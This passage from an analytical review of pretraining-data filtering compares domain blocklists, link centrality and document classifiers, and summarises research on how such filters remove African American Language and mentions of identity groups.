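Pleroma is software for running small social networks, each on its own server with its own address, so each server counts as a host. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022) used Perspective to score posts from many of these servers and classified 12.15% of them as toxic. The figure was 80.7% on one adult server, mostly because people there talked about sex, and between 7% and 23% on most of the others. A blocklist could easily exclude the adult server, but there is no obvious cutoff among the rest. If their shares were spread evenly from 7% to 23%, the choice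 of server would account for less than 2% of the variance in whether a post is toxic. This isn't directly comparable with 0.43 to 0.62, because yes-or-no labels on short posts produce lower figures than graded scores on whole pages. It still suggests that, once the few extreme hosts are removed, a post's address is a weak predictor of whether it is abusive.

Reddit is a single host with thousands of separate communities, called subreddits. About 0.8% of its comments are toxic, with higher rates in some subreddits, according to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022). Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, found that in many political subreddits, the share of toxic comments stayed stable for months and differed from the share elsewhere. It was low in r/NeutralPolitics and high in r/uncensorednews. Newcomers nearly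 matched the subreddit's usual level of toxicity in their first comment, but did not change how they commented in other political subreddits.

The source of a comment can predict its toxicity if "source" means the community rather than the website. An ICC calculated by host would count all the differences between subreddits as variation within one host. A filter could still use these differences because the page's address includes the subreddit's name, but someone would have to list subreddits one by one.

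The closest figures for ordinary web pages come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which studied OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked corpus that OpenAI built for GPT-2. It found that 2.1% of the documents scored at least 0.5 on the Perspective toxicity classifier. News sites rated more factually reliable tended to have a smaller share of toxic documents, but the rank correlation was only −0.35. Pages shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or restricted were substantially more toxic than other pages.

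OpenAI had tried to use this kind of information by leaving out links from a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. Even so, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's own corpus were toxic, twice the share in the open copy. The two corpora cover different periods, so the comparison doesn't show that the blocklist was useless, but the blocklist clearly missed a lot. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents to r/The_Donald, a subreddit that Reddit had restricted by the time of their study.

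A source also predicts some properties of its articles better than others. *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2023) compared experts' labels for individual political news articles with ratings of the outlets. The outlet's political leaning matched the article's in over 95% of cases, though this figure is somewhat inflated because articles with no clear leaning were excluded. Credibility matched in only 51% of cases. Of the articles from outlets rated as unreliable, 32% were at least partly false, compared with 24% of those from outlets rated as reliable. Bipartisan Report was rated as a fake news source, but only 12 of its 76 articles contained a significant falsehood, compared with 32 of 79 from News Busters, which was rated as reliable.

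The sample covers only 18 outlets over ten days in 2018, so the 51% figure may not hold for other outlets or periods. Still, a blocklist of "misinformation sites" built from such ratings would have removed about two accurate articles for every false one, and left many false ones in.

Other harmful pages are on sites that there is no obvious reason to block. One of Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic text in the self-harm category is a page of advice on vomiting quickly and quietly, from a website whose name suggests that it is about soundproofing.

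### Links are a weak guide to quality

Rating millions of hosts takes a lot of work, and it would be convenient if the links between them already contained the answer. A site that many others link to has presumably done something to deserve it. Harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses to decide what to fetch, puts a number on this:

H(*v*) = Σ 1 / d(*u*, *v*),

where the sum runs over all other hosts *u*, and d(*u*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *u* to *v*. Hosts that are one or two clicks away from much of the web score highest. PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine, is similar but gives more credit for links from hosts that themselves have a high PageRank.

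To test these measures, Ostendorff simulated a crawler that can fetch only 10% of the available pages and takes hosts in a fixed order. Ordering hosts by harmonic centrality produced 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. A hypothetical crawler that knows every host's share of high-quality pages in advance got 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also reduced the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) in the crawl from 422 to 223.

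The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it also tests a source-level filter that keeps a tenth of a corpus. A random tenth contains about a tenth of the good pages. The oracle's tenth therefore contained 40% to 80% of them, and no list of whole hosts could have done better on this sample. The true maximum is probably lower, because with fewer than six sampled pages per host on average, some hosts will look uniformly good by luck, which inflates the oracle's result.

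Centrality is a weak predictor partly because language affects both centrality and classifier scores. DCLM's classifier, the one for which centrality did worse than random, scores non-English hosts far higher than English ones, and centrality also varies with language. The rank correlation between centrality and DCLM score is −0.08 over all hosts but +0.06 among English hosts alone, so mixing the languages reverses the sign. Even among English hosts, the correlation is close to zero for DCLM and only 0.24 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the highest of any. Ostendorff's other explanation, which seems more important, is that the best-connected hosts contain both good and bad pages.

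An earlier experiment supports this. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated three crawlers on a collection of 900 million English pages, let each gather 20 million pages, and trained a 411-million-parameter model on each set. It compared these models' benchmark scores with those of a model trained on pages from the top tenth of the whole collection, as ranked by DCLM's classifier.

| How the crawler chose its next pages | Score as a share of the best case |
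|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 69.5% |
| At random | 78.1% |
| Highest classifier score first | 95.3% |

Following the most-linked pages was worse than choosing pages at random, and language can't be the reason because all the pages were in English. Yu and colleagues also found that pages with high scores tend to link to other pages with high scores. Knowing which pages link to a page may therefore help predict its score even where the number of links does not. Most source-level filters in use don't use this information, except those that start from links approved by forum users.

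Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested PageRank as a filter in *DataComp-LM*, the paper that introduced the DCLM corpus. They divided their text into fifths by the PageRank of its host and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each. All five models did worse than one trained on a random sample of the whole. If PageRank were merely irrelevant, each fifth should have done about as well as the random sample. One possible explanation is that a model needs text from both well-connected and obscure sites, and any single fifth has too little variety.

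### Mixing central and peripheral sites

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested this idea directly in June 2026 with a method called WebGraphMix. Their main measure is betweenness centrality, which is high for hosts that connect otherwise separate parts of the web:

c(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*).

Here σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths from host *s* to host *t*, σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and the sum covers all pairs of other hosts. Facebook, Google and YouTube rank near the top. Examples from the bottom include a dance-film company, a personal blog of creative writing and a site for sex education workshops.

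The team computed this score for 13.9 million hosts and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections from the same corpus.

| Training text | Average score on 23 tasks |
|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 39.8% |
| Hosts with the highest scores on a measure close to PageRank | 39.6% |
| Half from central hosts, half from peripheral ones | 41.4% |
| Pages with the highest DCLM classifier scores | 42.3% |
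| Central-peripheral mix, with the classifier added | 43.8% |

The mix is a source-level method because it doesn't use a page's text. It gained 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the document-level classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so a host's position in the web seems to provide some information that the classifier doesn't get from the text. When centrality was measured by betweenness, text from peripheral hosts raised scores on science and factual knowledge by 1.2 points over random sampling, while text from central hosts lowered them slightly. Both raised scores on symbolic reasoning.

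Badoni and colleagues tried several centrality measures and mixing ratios on the same 23 tasks and reported the best, which biases the best result upward. All 18 of their combinations with the classifier beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Selection is less likely to explain that pattern, but all 18 comparisons depend on a single baseline figure. For models with 400 million parameters, the best mix without the classifier gained only 0.1 points.

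Even if the gain is real, it supports balancing sources rather than trusting well-connected ones. An allowlist of central hosts would have admitted Facebook and excluded the sex education workshops. None of these experiments measured toxicity, so it is unknown whether links predict abuse any better than they predict quality.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how these facts affect the choice of filter. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages from three kinds of site.

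| Kind of site | Harmful pages | Benign pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive sites | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Forums | 200 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Everything else | 35 | 6,965 | 7,000 |
| All sites | 685 | 9,315 | 10,000 |

The developer has a complete list of the abusive sites and a classifier that, on any site, catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly drops 2% of benign ones. The next table compares four ways of using the list and the classifier.

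| Method | Harmful pages left | Benign pages dropped | Harmful share of remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the abusive sites | 235 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Block the forums as well | 35 | 2,350 | 0.5% |
| Classifier only | 137 | 186 | 1.5% |
| Block the abusive sites, then run the classifier | 47 | 235 | 0.5% |

Blocking the abusive sites removes two thirds of the harmful pages and few benign ones. Extending the blocklist to the forums removes another 200 harmful pages, most of those left, but also removes 2,300 more benign pages. Applying the classifier after the original blocklist instead leaves nearly as few harmful pages and removes a tenth as many benign ones.

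If all sites of one kind have the same share of harmful pages, the site accounts for 59% of the variance in whether a page in this corpus is harmful, which is within Ostendorff's range for quality scores. But after the abusive sites are removed, the site accounts for less than 5% of the variance among the remaining pages. A fairly high ICC can come almost entirely from a few extreme sites, and in that case adding more sites to the blocklist after those few does little good.

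Sampling has the same limit. Among three random pages from an abusive site, at least two will be harmful 97% of the time. If 8% of a forum's pages are harmful, three random pages from it will all be harmless 78% of the time. Even if a sample measured that 8% exactly, the developer still wouldn't know which pages to drop.

The ranking of the methods depends on the classifier, which has to catch more than 66% of harmful pages to leave fewer than the blocklist does. HarmFormer, from Mendu and colleagues, catches 81% of toxic pages overall but 44% of those in the hate and violence category. At the 44% rate, it would leave 384 harmful pages in this corpus, compared with 235 for the blocklist. The blocklist would also do worse in practice, because real lists of hateful sites are far from complete.

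Harmful pages are also rarer in real corpora than the 6.9% assumed in the example. At 6.9%, a quarter of the pages that the classifier drops are benign. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of pages in C4 are harmful. At that rate, with the same error rates, over half of the dropped pages would be benign.

Now suppose that 300 of the benign forum pages are in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, so that it wrongly drops 10% of them instead of 2%. (The 10% is invented as well; measured rates come in the next section.)

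| Method | Benign dialect pages dropped | Other benign pages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Block the abusive sites | 0 of 300 (0%) | 50 of 9,015 (0.6%) |
| Block the forums as well | 300 of 300 (100%) | 2,050 of 9,015 (23%) |
| Classifier only | 30 of 300 (10%) | 180 of 9,015 (2%) |
| Block the abusive sites, then run the classifier | 30 of 300 (10%) | 229 of 9,015 (2.5%) |

Blocking the forums removes all 300 pages in the dialect, regardless of their content, because its speakers write on forums. If half of those pages were on personal blogs instead, blocking the forums would remove only 150. The classifier would still remove 30, because its errors depend on how people write, whichever site they use. A source-level filter is therefore neutral between dialects only if their speakers use the same websites or if neither group uses the blocked sites much.

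The classifier skews the benign text less, lowering the dialect's share from 3.2% to 3.0%. But developers usually run several document-level filters in a row. If five filters each had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, only 59% of the benign dialect pages would survive, compared with 90% of the other benign pages, and the dialect's share would fall to 2.1%.

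## Whose language and whose identities do the filters remove?

The dialect figures in the last example are fictional, but researchers have measured real ones for many document-level filters. Nobody seems to have done the same for a domain blocklist or an allowlist, so most of what follows about source-level filters is inference.

Most of the dialect research concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans use. Some studies call it African American English. AAL has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means he drives regularly, and "he at home" omits the "is" that most other varieties require. Researchers compare AAL with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with White Americans and with most edited text.

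### The C4 word list

Dodge and colleagues took the first measurement in 2021 by comparing C4 with a version made without the word list. They could not tell who wrote each page, so they used a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, along with each tweet's location and US census data on race and ethnicity. The detector estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four varieties of English, and the team assigned each document to the most likely one.

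| Likeliest variety | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| AAL | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, the detector classed 97.8% of C4 as White-aligned and only 0.07% as AAL.

The list includes a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a word list can't account for who is speaking. These rates don't apply to some of the newest pipelines, such as FLUX, because they have dropped the list. But C4 is still in use, and the comparison remains the cleanest measurement of any filter's effect on dialect because both versions start from the same pages.

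### Twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same detector over 12 open corpora. The table shows some of these corpora and the main way each selects web text.

| Corpus | Main selection | AAL share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Domain blocklist and URL word score, with document rules against spam | 0.12% |
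| Dolma | Toxicity classifiers | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | Simple document rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | The same rules and the word list | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | Pages linked from Reddit | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Domain blocklist and document rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb with a quality classifier added | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is not very reliable. It is estimated from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points either way, and the document counts reported with it work out to 0.39%.

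The table offers only suggestive evidence about the two kinds of filter, because the corpora also draw on different crawls and differ in how they extract text, identify English and remove duplicates, any of which could change the share of AAL. RefinedWeb's share of AAL is more than one and a half times C4's and about the same as that of C4 without its word list, as we would expect if word lists remove dialect and blocklists don't. But FineWeb also uses a blocklist, and its share is only a quarter of RefinedWeb's.

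The two versions of C4 are the exception. The word list cuts the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while removing less than 8% of all documents. This roughly agrees with the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found. Document length doesn't seem to explain why AAL documents are removed more often. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, but AAL documents were about a third shorter than WME ones in the sample of RedPajama-v2 that Deas and colleagues used to test filters.

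FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are also fairly closely matched, and the share of AAL falls about thirtyfold from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu. But an educational filter removes most chatty writing in any dialect. Finding out how much of the fall is due to dialect itself would require comparing AAL and WME pages on the same subjects and in similar formats.

Deas and colleagues describe AAL as underrepresented relative to the US population. This is true of every corpus they examined, but it is weak evidence of what filters remove, because many AAL speakers presumably publish much of their writing in WME. AAL's share of the text before filtering is a better baseline, and even the least filtered corpora contain well under 1% AAL.

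### How reliable is the detector?

Three native speakers of AAL, all with some background in linguistics, read 1,054 of the texts that the detector picked out from the two versions of C4. They found AAL features in fewer than half. The share was lower at higher detector scores, falling from 44.7% of texts rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAL to 23.0% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The detector was trained on tweets, where a name like Lil Wayne may be a good clue to the writer's dialect, but on the wider web such a name is often a sign of spam.

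The true shares of AAL are therefore probably lower than those in the table, unless the detector also misses a lot of AAL. If we weight the annotators' results by the number of C4 documents in each band, about 42% of the documents rated at least 50% likely to contain AAL actually do.

The word list may remove more than 37% of genuine AAL. The annotators found genuine AAL more often among the texts that the list had removed than among those it had kept. If that holds beyond the sample, the list removes genuine AAL at a higher rate than it removes all the texts the detector flags.

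The list also removes some features of AAL more than others. A second program, which detects 17 grammatical constructions, found each of them less often after filtering. The missing verb in sentences like "he running" was the most common construction before filtering but ranked much lower afterwards. Since these features vary by region and class, Deas and colleagues suggest that the filter affects some AAL speakers more than others.

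### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 document-level filters, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, many quality classifiers and language models prompted to rate a page. They used texts from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number it rated at least 80% likely to be WME. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, so they are more likely to remove AAL. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

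The share of texts a filter removes depends on the developer's threshold as well as the scores, so a difference in average scores doesn't give the removal rate. The 80% cutoff is a bigger problem, because the annotators found AAL in less than a third of the C4 texts above it. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts counted as AAL in this experiment were keyword spam or other text that isn't AAL, and a good quality filter should score spam lower. The result of 13 out of 16 is therefore weaker evidence of bias against the dialect than it appears.

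A second experiment, which depended less on the detector, used hip-hop lyrics, tweets, and transcribed conversations between AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This suggests that the slang and spelling of lyrics and social media lower scores more than the grammar of AAL does, though the experiment had no WME texts of the same three kinds for comparison. The higher scores for conversation help little in practice, because transcripts of ordinary conversation are scarce on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

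In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments over 10,000 AAL tweets and 10,000 WME tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAL and 0.15 for WME. The gap was proportionally wider for "identity hate", at 0.046 against 0.005. Ghimire selected the tweets with the same dialect detector, again with an 80% cutoff, and calculated false positives assuming that every tweet was harmless. Some of the gap could therefore come from real differences in the tweets' content.

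Source-level pipelines also use these filters. RefinedWeb's language identifier is one of the 16 filters, and Deas and colleagues list language filters among those that score AAL lower. C4 is especially strict, keeping a page only if its language identifier gives at least a 99% probability that the text is English.

Deas and colleagues checked the web addresses of C4's AAL texts against a catalogue of 99,015 popular sites, and only about 5% matched. Most of the matches were entertainment sites, and many others were technology sites such as social media and forums. An allowlist of popular sites would therefore remove nearly all of this text. A pornography blocklist would probably remove much less, unless it included a large forum or blogging platform. There is no comparable figure for WME, and a good deal of WME text must also come from obscure sites, so we can't tell which dialect an allowlist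 would affect more.

### Lyrics, adverts and imitations

Losing AAL text matters less if the text was a poor example of how AAL speakers write and talk, and there is some evidence that it was. Of the texts in filtered C4 that the annotators agreed contained AAL features, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." Others were forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. About 12% of the texts that the detector flagged in filtered C4 shared a string of eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but they differ from how most people write to a chatbot.

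As intended, the word list also removed many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a language model to write. The annotators considered 24.5% of the remaining texts stereotyped and 28.9% unsuitable. These texts often passed the filter because the writer had disguised a listed word with asterisks or a misspelling.

These last figures are less reliable than the others because the annotators agreed no more often than chance on which texts were stereotyped, and only slightly on suitability. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

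If the text contains many caricatures, that is a stronger argument against the filter than for it, because a developer would want to remove only the caricatures, and a word list can't do that. Deas and colleagues instead recommend involving AAL speakers in choosing the sources.

A model may also need to understand questions asked in AAL even if it answers in WME. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote WME.

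### Mentions of people

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term in the text that C4's word list removed, and found that the list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. They then read a sample of 50 removed documents. The list was supposed to catch offensive or sexual text, but 22% of the sampled documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

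Stranisci and Hardmeier also matched about 128,000 mentions of named people in each sample to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and broke down the removal rates by gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
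|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

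Word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, though Perspective removes both at nearly the same rate. Quality classifiers remove mentions of men at higher rates. The filters show no consistent pattern by origin. C4's word list removes more mentions of Western people, while Hatebase removes more mentions of post-colonial people.

Part of the gender gap is due to pornography. Among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. A developer who wants to exclude pornography will have to accept some of this gap, and a blocklist of pornographic sites would probably cause it too.

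The filters change the overall gender balance only slightly compared with the imbalance that already existed. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, C4's word list lowers this to 21.2%, and the quality classifier based on Reddit links raises it to 24.7%.

The removal of harmful text does not explain why men lose out under quality classifiers. The classifier based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful.

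The toxicity classifiers also differ in what they flag. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. The other two also flagged most of the sentences that Perspective did, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier did. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed largely different text.

Few developers check whose language or identities their filters remove. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma as an exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. The survey lists only one model, Falcon, whose developers describe using a domain blocklist. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters themselves, but did not include a domain blocklist.

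### A 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to words for gender and nationality. They tested four document-level filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each of three filters flagged. The fourth filter, a classifier called HateBERT, flagged less than 1% for every group.

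| Group mentioned | C4 word list | Hatebase slur list | Dolma's toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 |

The paper calculates these percentages only from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, which is why they are much higher than the 1.6% to 4.2% in the earlier study. They don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a mention of each group. If filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, and the word list was responsible for 8 of those 10, the rate would be 80%, although the list would have removed only 0.8% of the mentions.

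Even this description can't be quite right, because the base must include some sentences that no filter flagged. If every sentence had at least one flag, the rates for the four filters would add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The table can still show which groups the word list treats differently from the classifiers, but not how much text about each group a developer would lose.

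The word list alone accounts for nearly all of the excess flagging. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase both flag transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The paper's conclusion that filters in general flag marginalised groups too often is therefore broader than its results support.

The Central American figure of 99.3% is odd. Such a high rate for a list of mostly sexual words suggests a large batch of similar pages, possibly pornographic adverts, rather than ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras. The paper also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm while people use it, and they flagged between 66% and 99% of the same sentences. This fits that explanation, but the guardrails could share the word list's bias, and their results did agree more with the word list's than with the other filters'.

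Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. One of these, flagged only by Dolma's classifier, described how doctors examine warts. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information of this kind, and 54 because they expressed a political view.

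The 88.5% figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately picked more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are likely to be borderline. Asking the students what harm removal might do may also have encouraged them to keep more. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Still, even a much lower figure would mean that the filters discard a lot of text that a reasonable person would keep.

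Like the earlier study, the audit did not test a domain blocklist. Such a blocklist filters pages by address, so the word "transgender" on a page can't affect whether the page is removed, whereas it seems to under C4's list. A domain blocklist could still remove many pages about transgender people if those pages were concentrated on blocked sites.

### School newspapers

A quality classifier can favour some writers over others without reference to race or gender. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this with 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. They used each school's location to link its articles to census data on the neighbourhood.

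OpenAI has not released the classifier it used for GPT-3, so the team built a replica from the published description. On new text, the replica correctly distinguished the good examples from ordinary crawled pages 92% of the time. It gave higher scores to the newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

The team looked at which features of opinion pieces affect the classifier's scores. Compared with an article about food, one about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and one about sports 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. These features explain only a third of the variation in scores, but they show how a classifier with no information about schools can still give higher scores to those whose students write long political articles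 than to those whose students write short personal ones.

Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other standards, including the factual reliability of news sources and literary prizes, and found that they didn't match. This counts against the explanation that richer schools get higher scores simply because they teach better writing. The school newspapers are not a representative sample of American schools, since they all used the same website template, and teachers probably edited some of the articles. But the finding that scores vary with class and place within a single kind of writing doesn't depend on a representative sample.

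Each school newspaper has its own website. A document-level filter would remove some articles from a poor rural school's newspaper and keep others. If a developer instead filtered by source, rating each website by scoring a few of its pages as in Ostendorff's simulated crawler, the same classifier could exclude the whole newspaper, which would make the skew worse.

*AboutMe* (2024), by Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, examines the same question using people's descriptions of themselves on their websites. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite it as evidence that language filters have cultural biases that can exclude speakers of non-standard English.

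### Who writes on the chosen sites

Choosing text by source also skews whose writing is included, because some people are much more likely than others to write for the chosen sites. Gururangan and colleagues reviewed research on who writes for the most popular sources. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and few come from rural areas. News organisations follow style guides that favour formal writing. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 17% of US newsroom staff, compared with 37% of the population. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

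In OpenWebText, which follows Reddit users' links, 1% of the 311,000 websites supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian are the largest sources, with 1.5% each. No program rejected AAL or rural writing, but the corpus has less than half of C4's share of AAL, even though C4 was filtered with a notorious word list. Reddit users could produce this result without objecting to anyone's language, by linking mostly to sites where few people write in AAL.

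An allowlist could include sites because their authors are missing from other corpora. The balance of the allowlist used to build ROOTS depended on who contributed to the list. Nobody appears to have measured how much AAL such a list can add.

The crawl covers countries unevenly, and neither method can restore pages that the crawler didn't collect. Dodge and colleagues found that 51% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%, although tens of millions of people speak English in each. The true gap is smaller, because many Indian and Nigerian sites are hosted on American servers.

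### From skewed data to skewed behavior

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes language models' poor handling of AAL as a direct result of how little AAL the training data contain. This is plausible, but a proper test would require pretraining two models on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, and comparing how each handles AAL. None of the studies below does this.

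The filter also may not make much difference to how well a model handles AAL. Without the word list filter, C4 would contain 0.11% AAL instead of 0.07%. A model might handle AAL better with that increase, or 0.11% might be nearly as inadequate as 0.07%.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), by Albert Xu and colleagues, is probably the closest thing to a test. Stranisci and colleagues cite it for the finding that filtering out text with identity markers can make a model work worse for the people those markers refer to. As its title indicates, the paper is about detoxifying language models, which developers can also do after pretraining, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering a corpus.

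Besides handling AAL poorly, models can show bias against its speakers, as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed. As Haq and Saldías summarise it, the models produced fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative judgements about people when only their dialect suggested it. The gap was widest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Models could have learned these associations from text that filters failed to remove, including the caricatures described above. If so, filtering could reduce the bias by removing some stereotyped text, or increase it by removing ordinary AAL that might have counteracted the stereotypes.

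*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 17,479 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and their translations into White Mainstream English (WME). The researchers split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation, then measured how predictable each continuation was for each model. For all six models, the WME continuation was more predictable after a WME opening, as it should be, but also after an AAL opening. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for WME.

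People wrote the AAL tweets, but another language model, Gemini, generated the WME translations. Machine-written text tends to be easy for language models to predict, and this alone could produce some of the preference.

The researchers also asked the models directly which continuation fitted better. Most still chose WME after an AAL opening. Gemma 3 chose AAL 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate test set, so it may not be much of an exception. Llama 3.1 chose AAL 41% of the time on that test set. Meta relied on blocklists for Llama 3, so blocklists don't seem to guarantee that a model will follow its user's dialect.

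Post-training could cause some of this behavior whatever the pretraining data contained. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues cited by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on AAL texts and tended to score them lower. An assistant trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid AAL.

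Haq and Saldías's experiment shows how hard it is to predict a model's behavior from its training data. They asked Gemma 3 for short completions of the same 2,219 unfinished sentences under several conditions. When the user claimed to be a Black man, the model failed to complete the sentence 630 times, nearly always because it asked for more information rather than refusing. When the request was in AAL and didn't mention race, the model failed only 116 times. If a shortage of AAL in training were the main problem, we might have expected the AAL request to cause more failures than the claim about identity.

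The effect that the researchers call a "dialect jailbreak" probably has little to do with dialect. A plain WME request with no personal details led to 95 such failures, almost as few as the AAL request. Whether users described themselves made the difference. The AAL request was also a single sentence that the researchers had drafted with help from a language model. The other model in the study, Qwen 3, never refused.

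## Do models trained on filtered text get worse at recognising toxicity?

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) compared models pretrained on unfiltered data with models pretrained after individual documents or whole sources were removed. Removing toxic documents made the models write less toxic text, but also made them slightly worse at recognising toxicity. Removing books or web pages had both effects too, but reduced toxic writing much less.

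### How the experiment worked

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training text at a time. They used C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, an open corpus that combines 22 collections of books, web pages, scientific papers, code and other text.

For document-level filtering, they scored documents with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and dropped those above a threshold, testing five thresholds in all. They also tried C4's word list and a quality classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books, which Google used for its PaLM model. To filter by source, they sorted the Pile's collections into nine groups, such as books or legal documents, and left out one group at a time. Most of these groups are much broader than the websites on a blocklist, and only Wikipedia corresponds to a single host.

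To measure how well each model identifies toxicity, the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples of offensive and harmless text, then ran four tests on new examples from three datasets. The score on each test is the chance that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The unfiltered C4 model averaged 88.9%.

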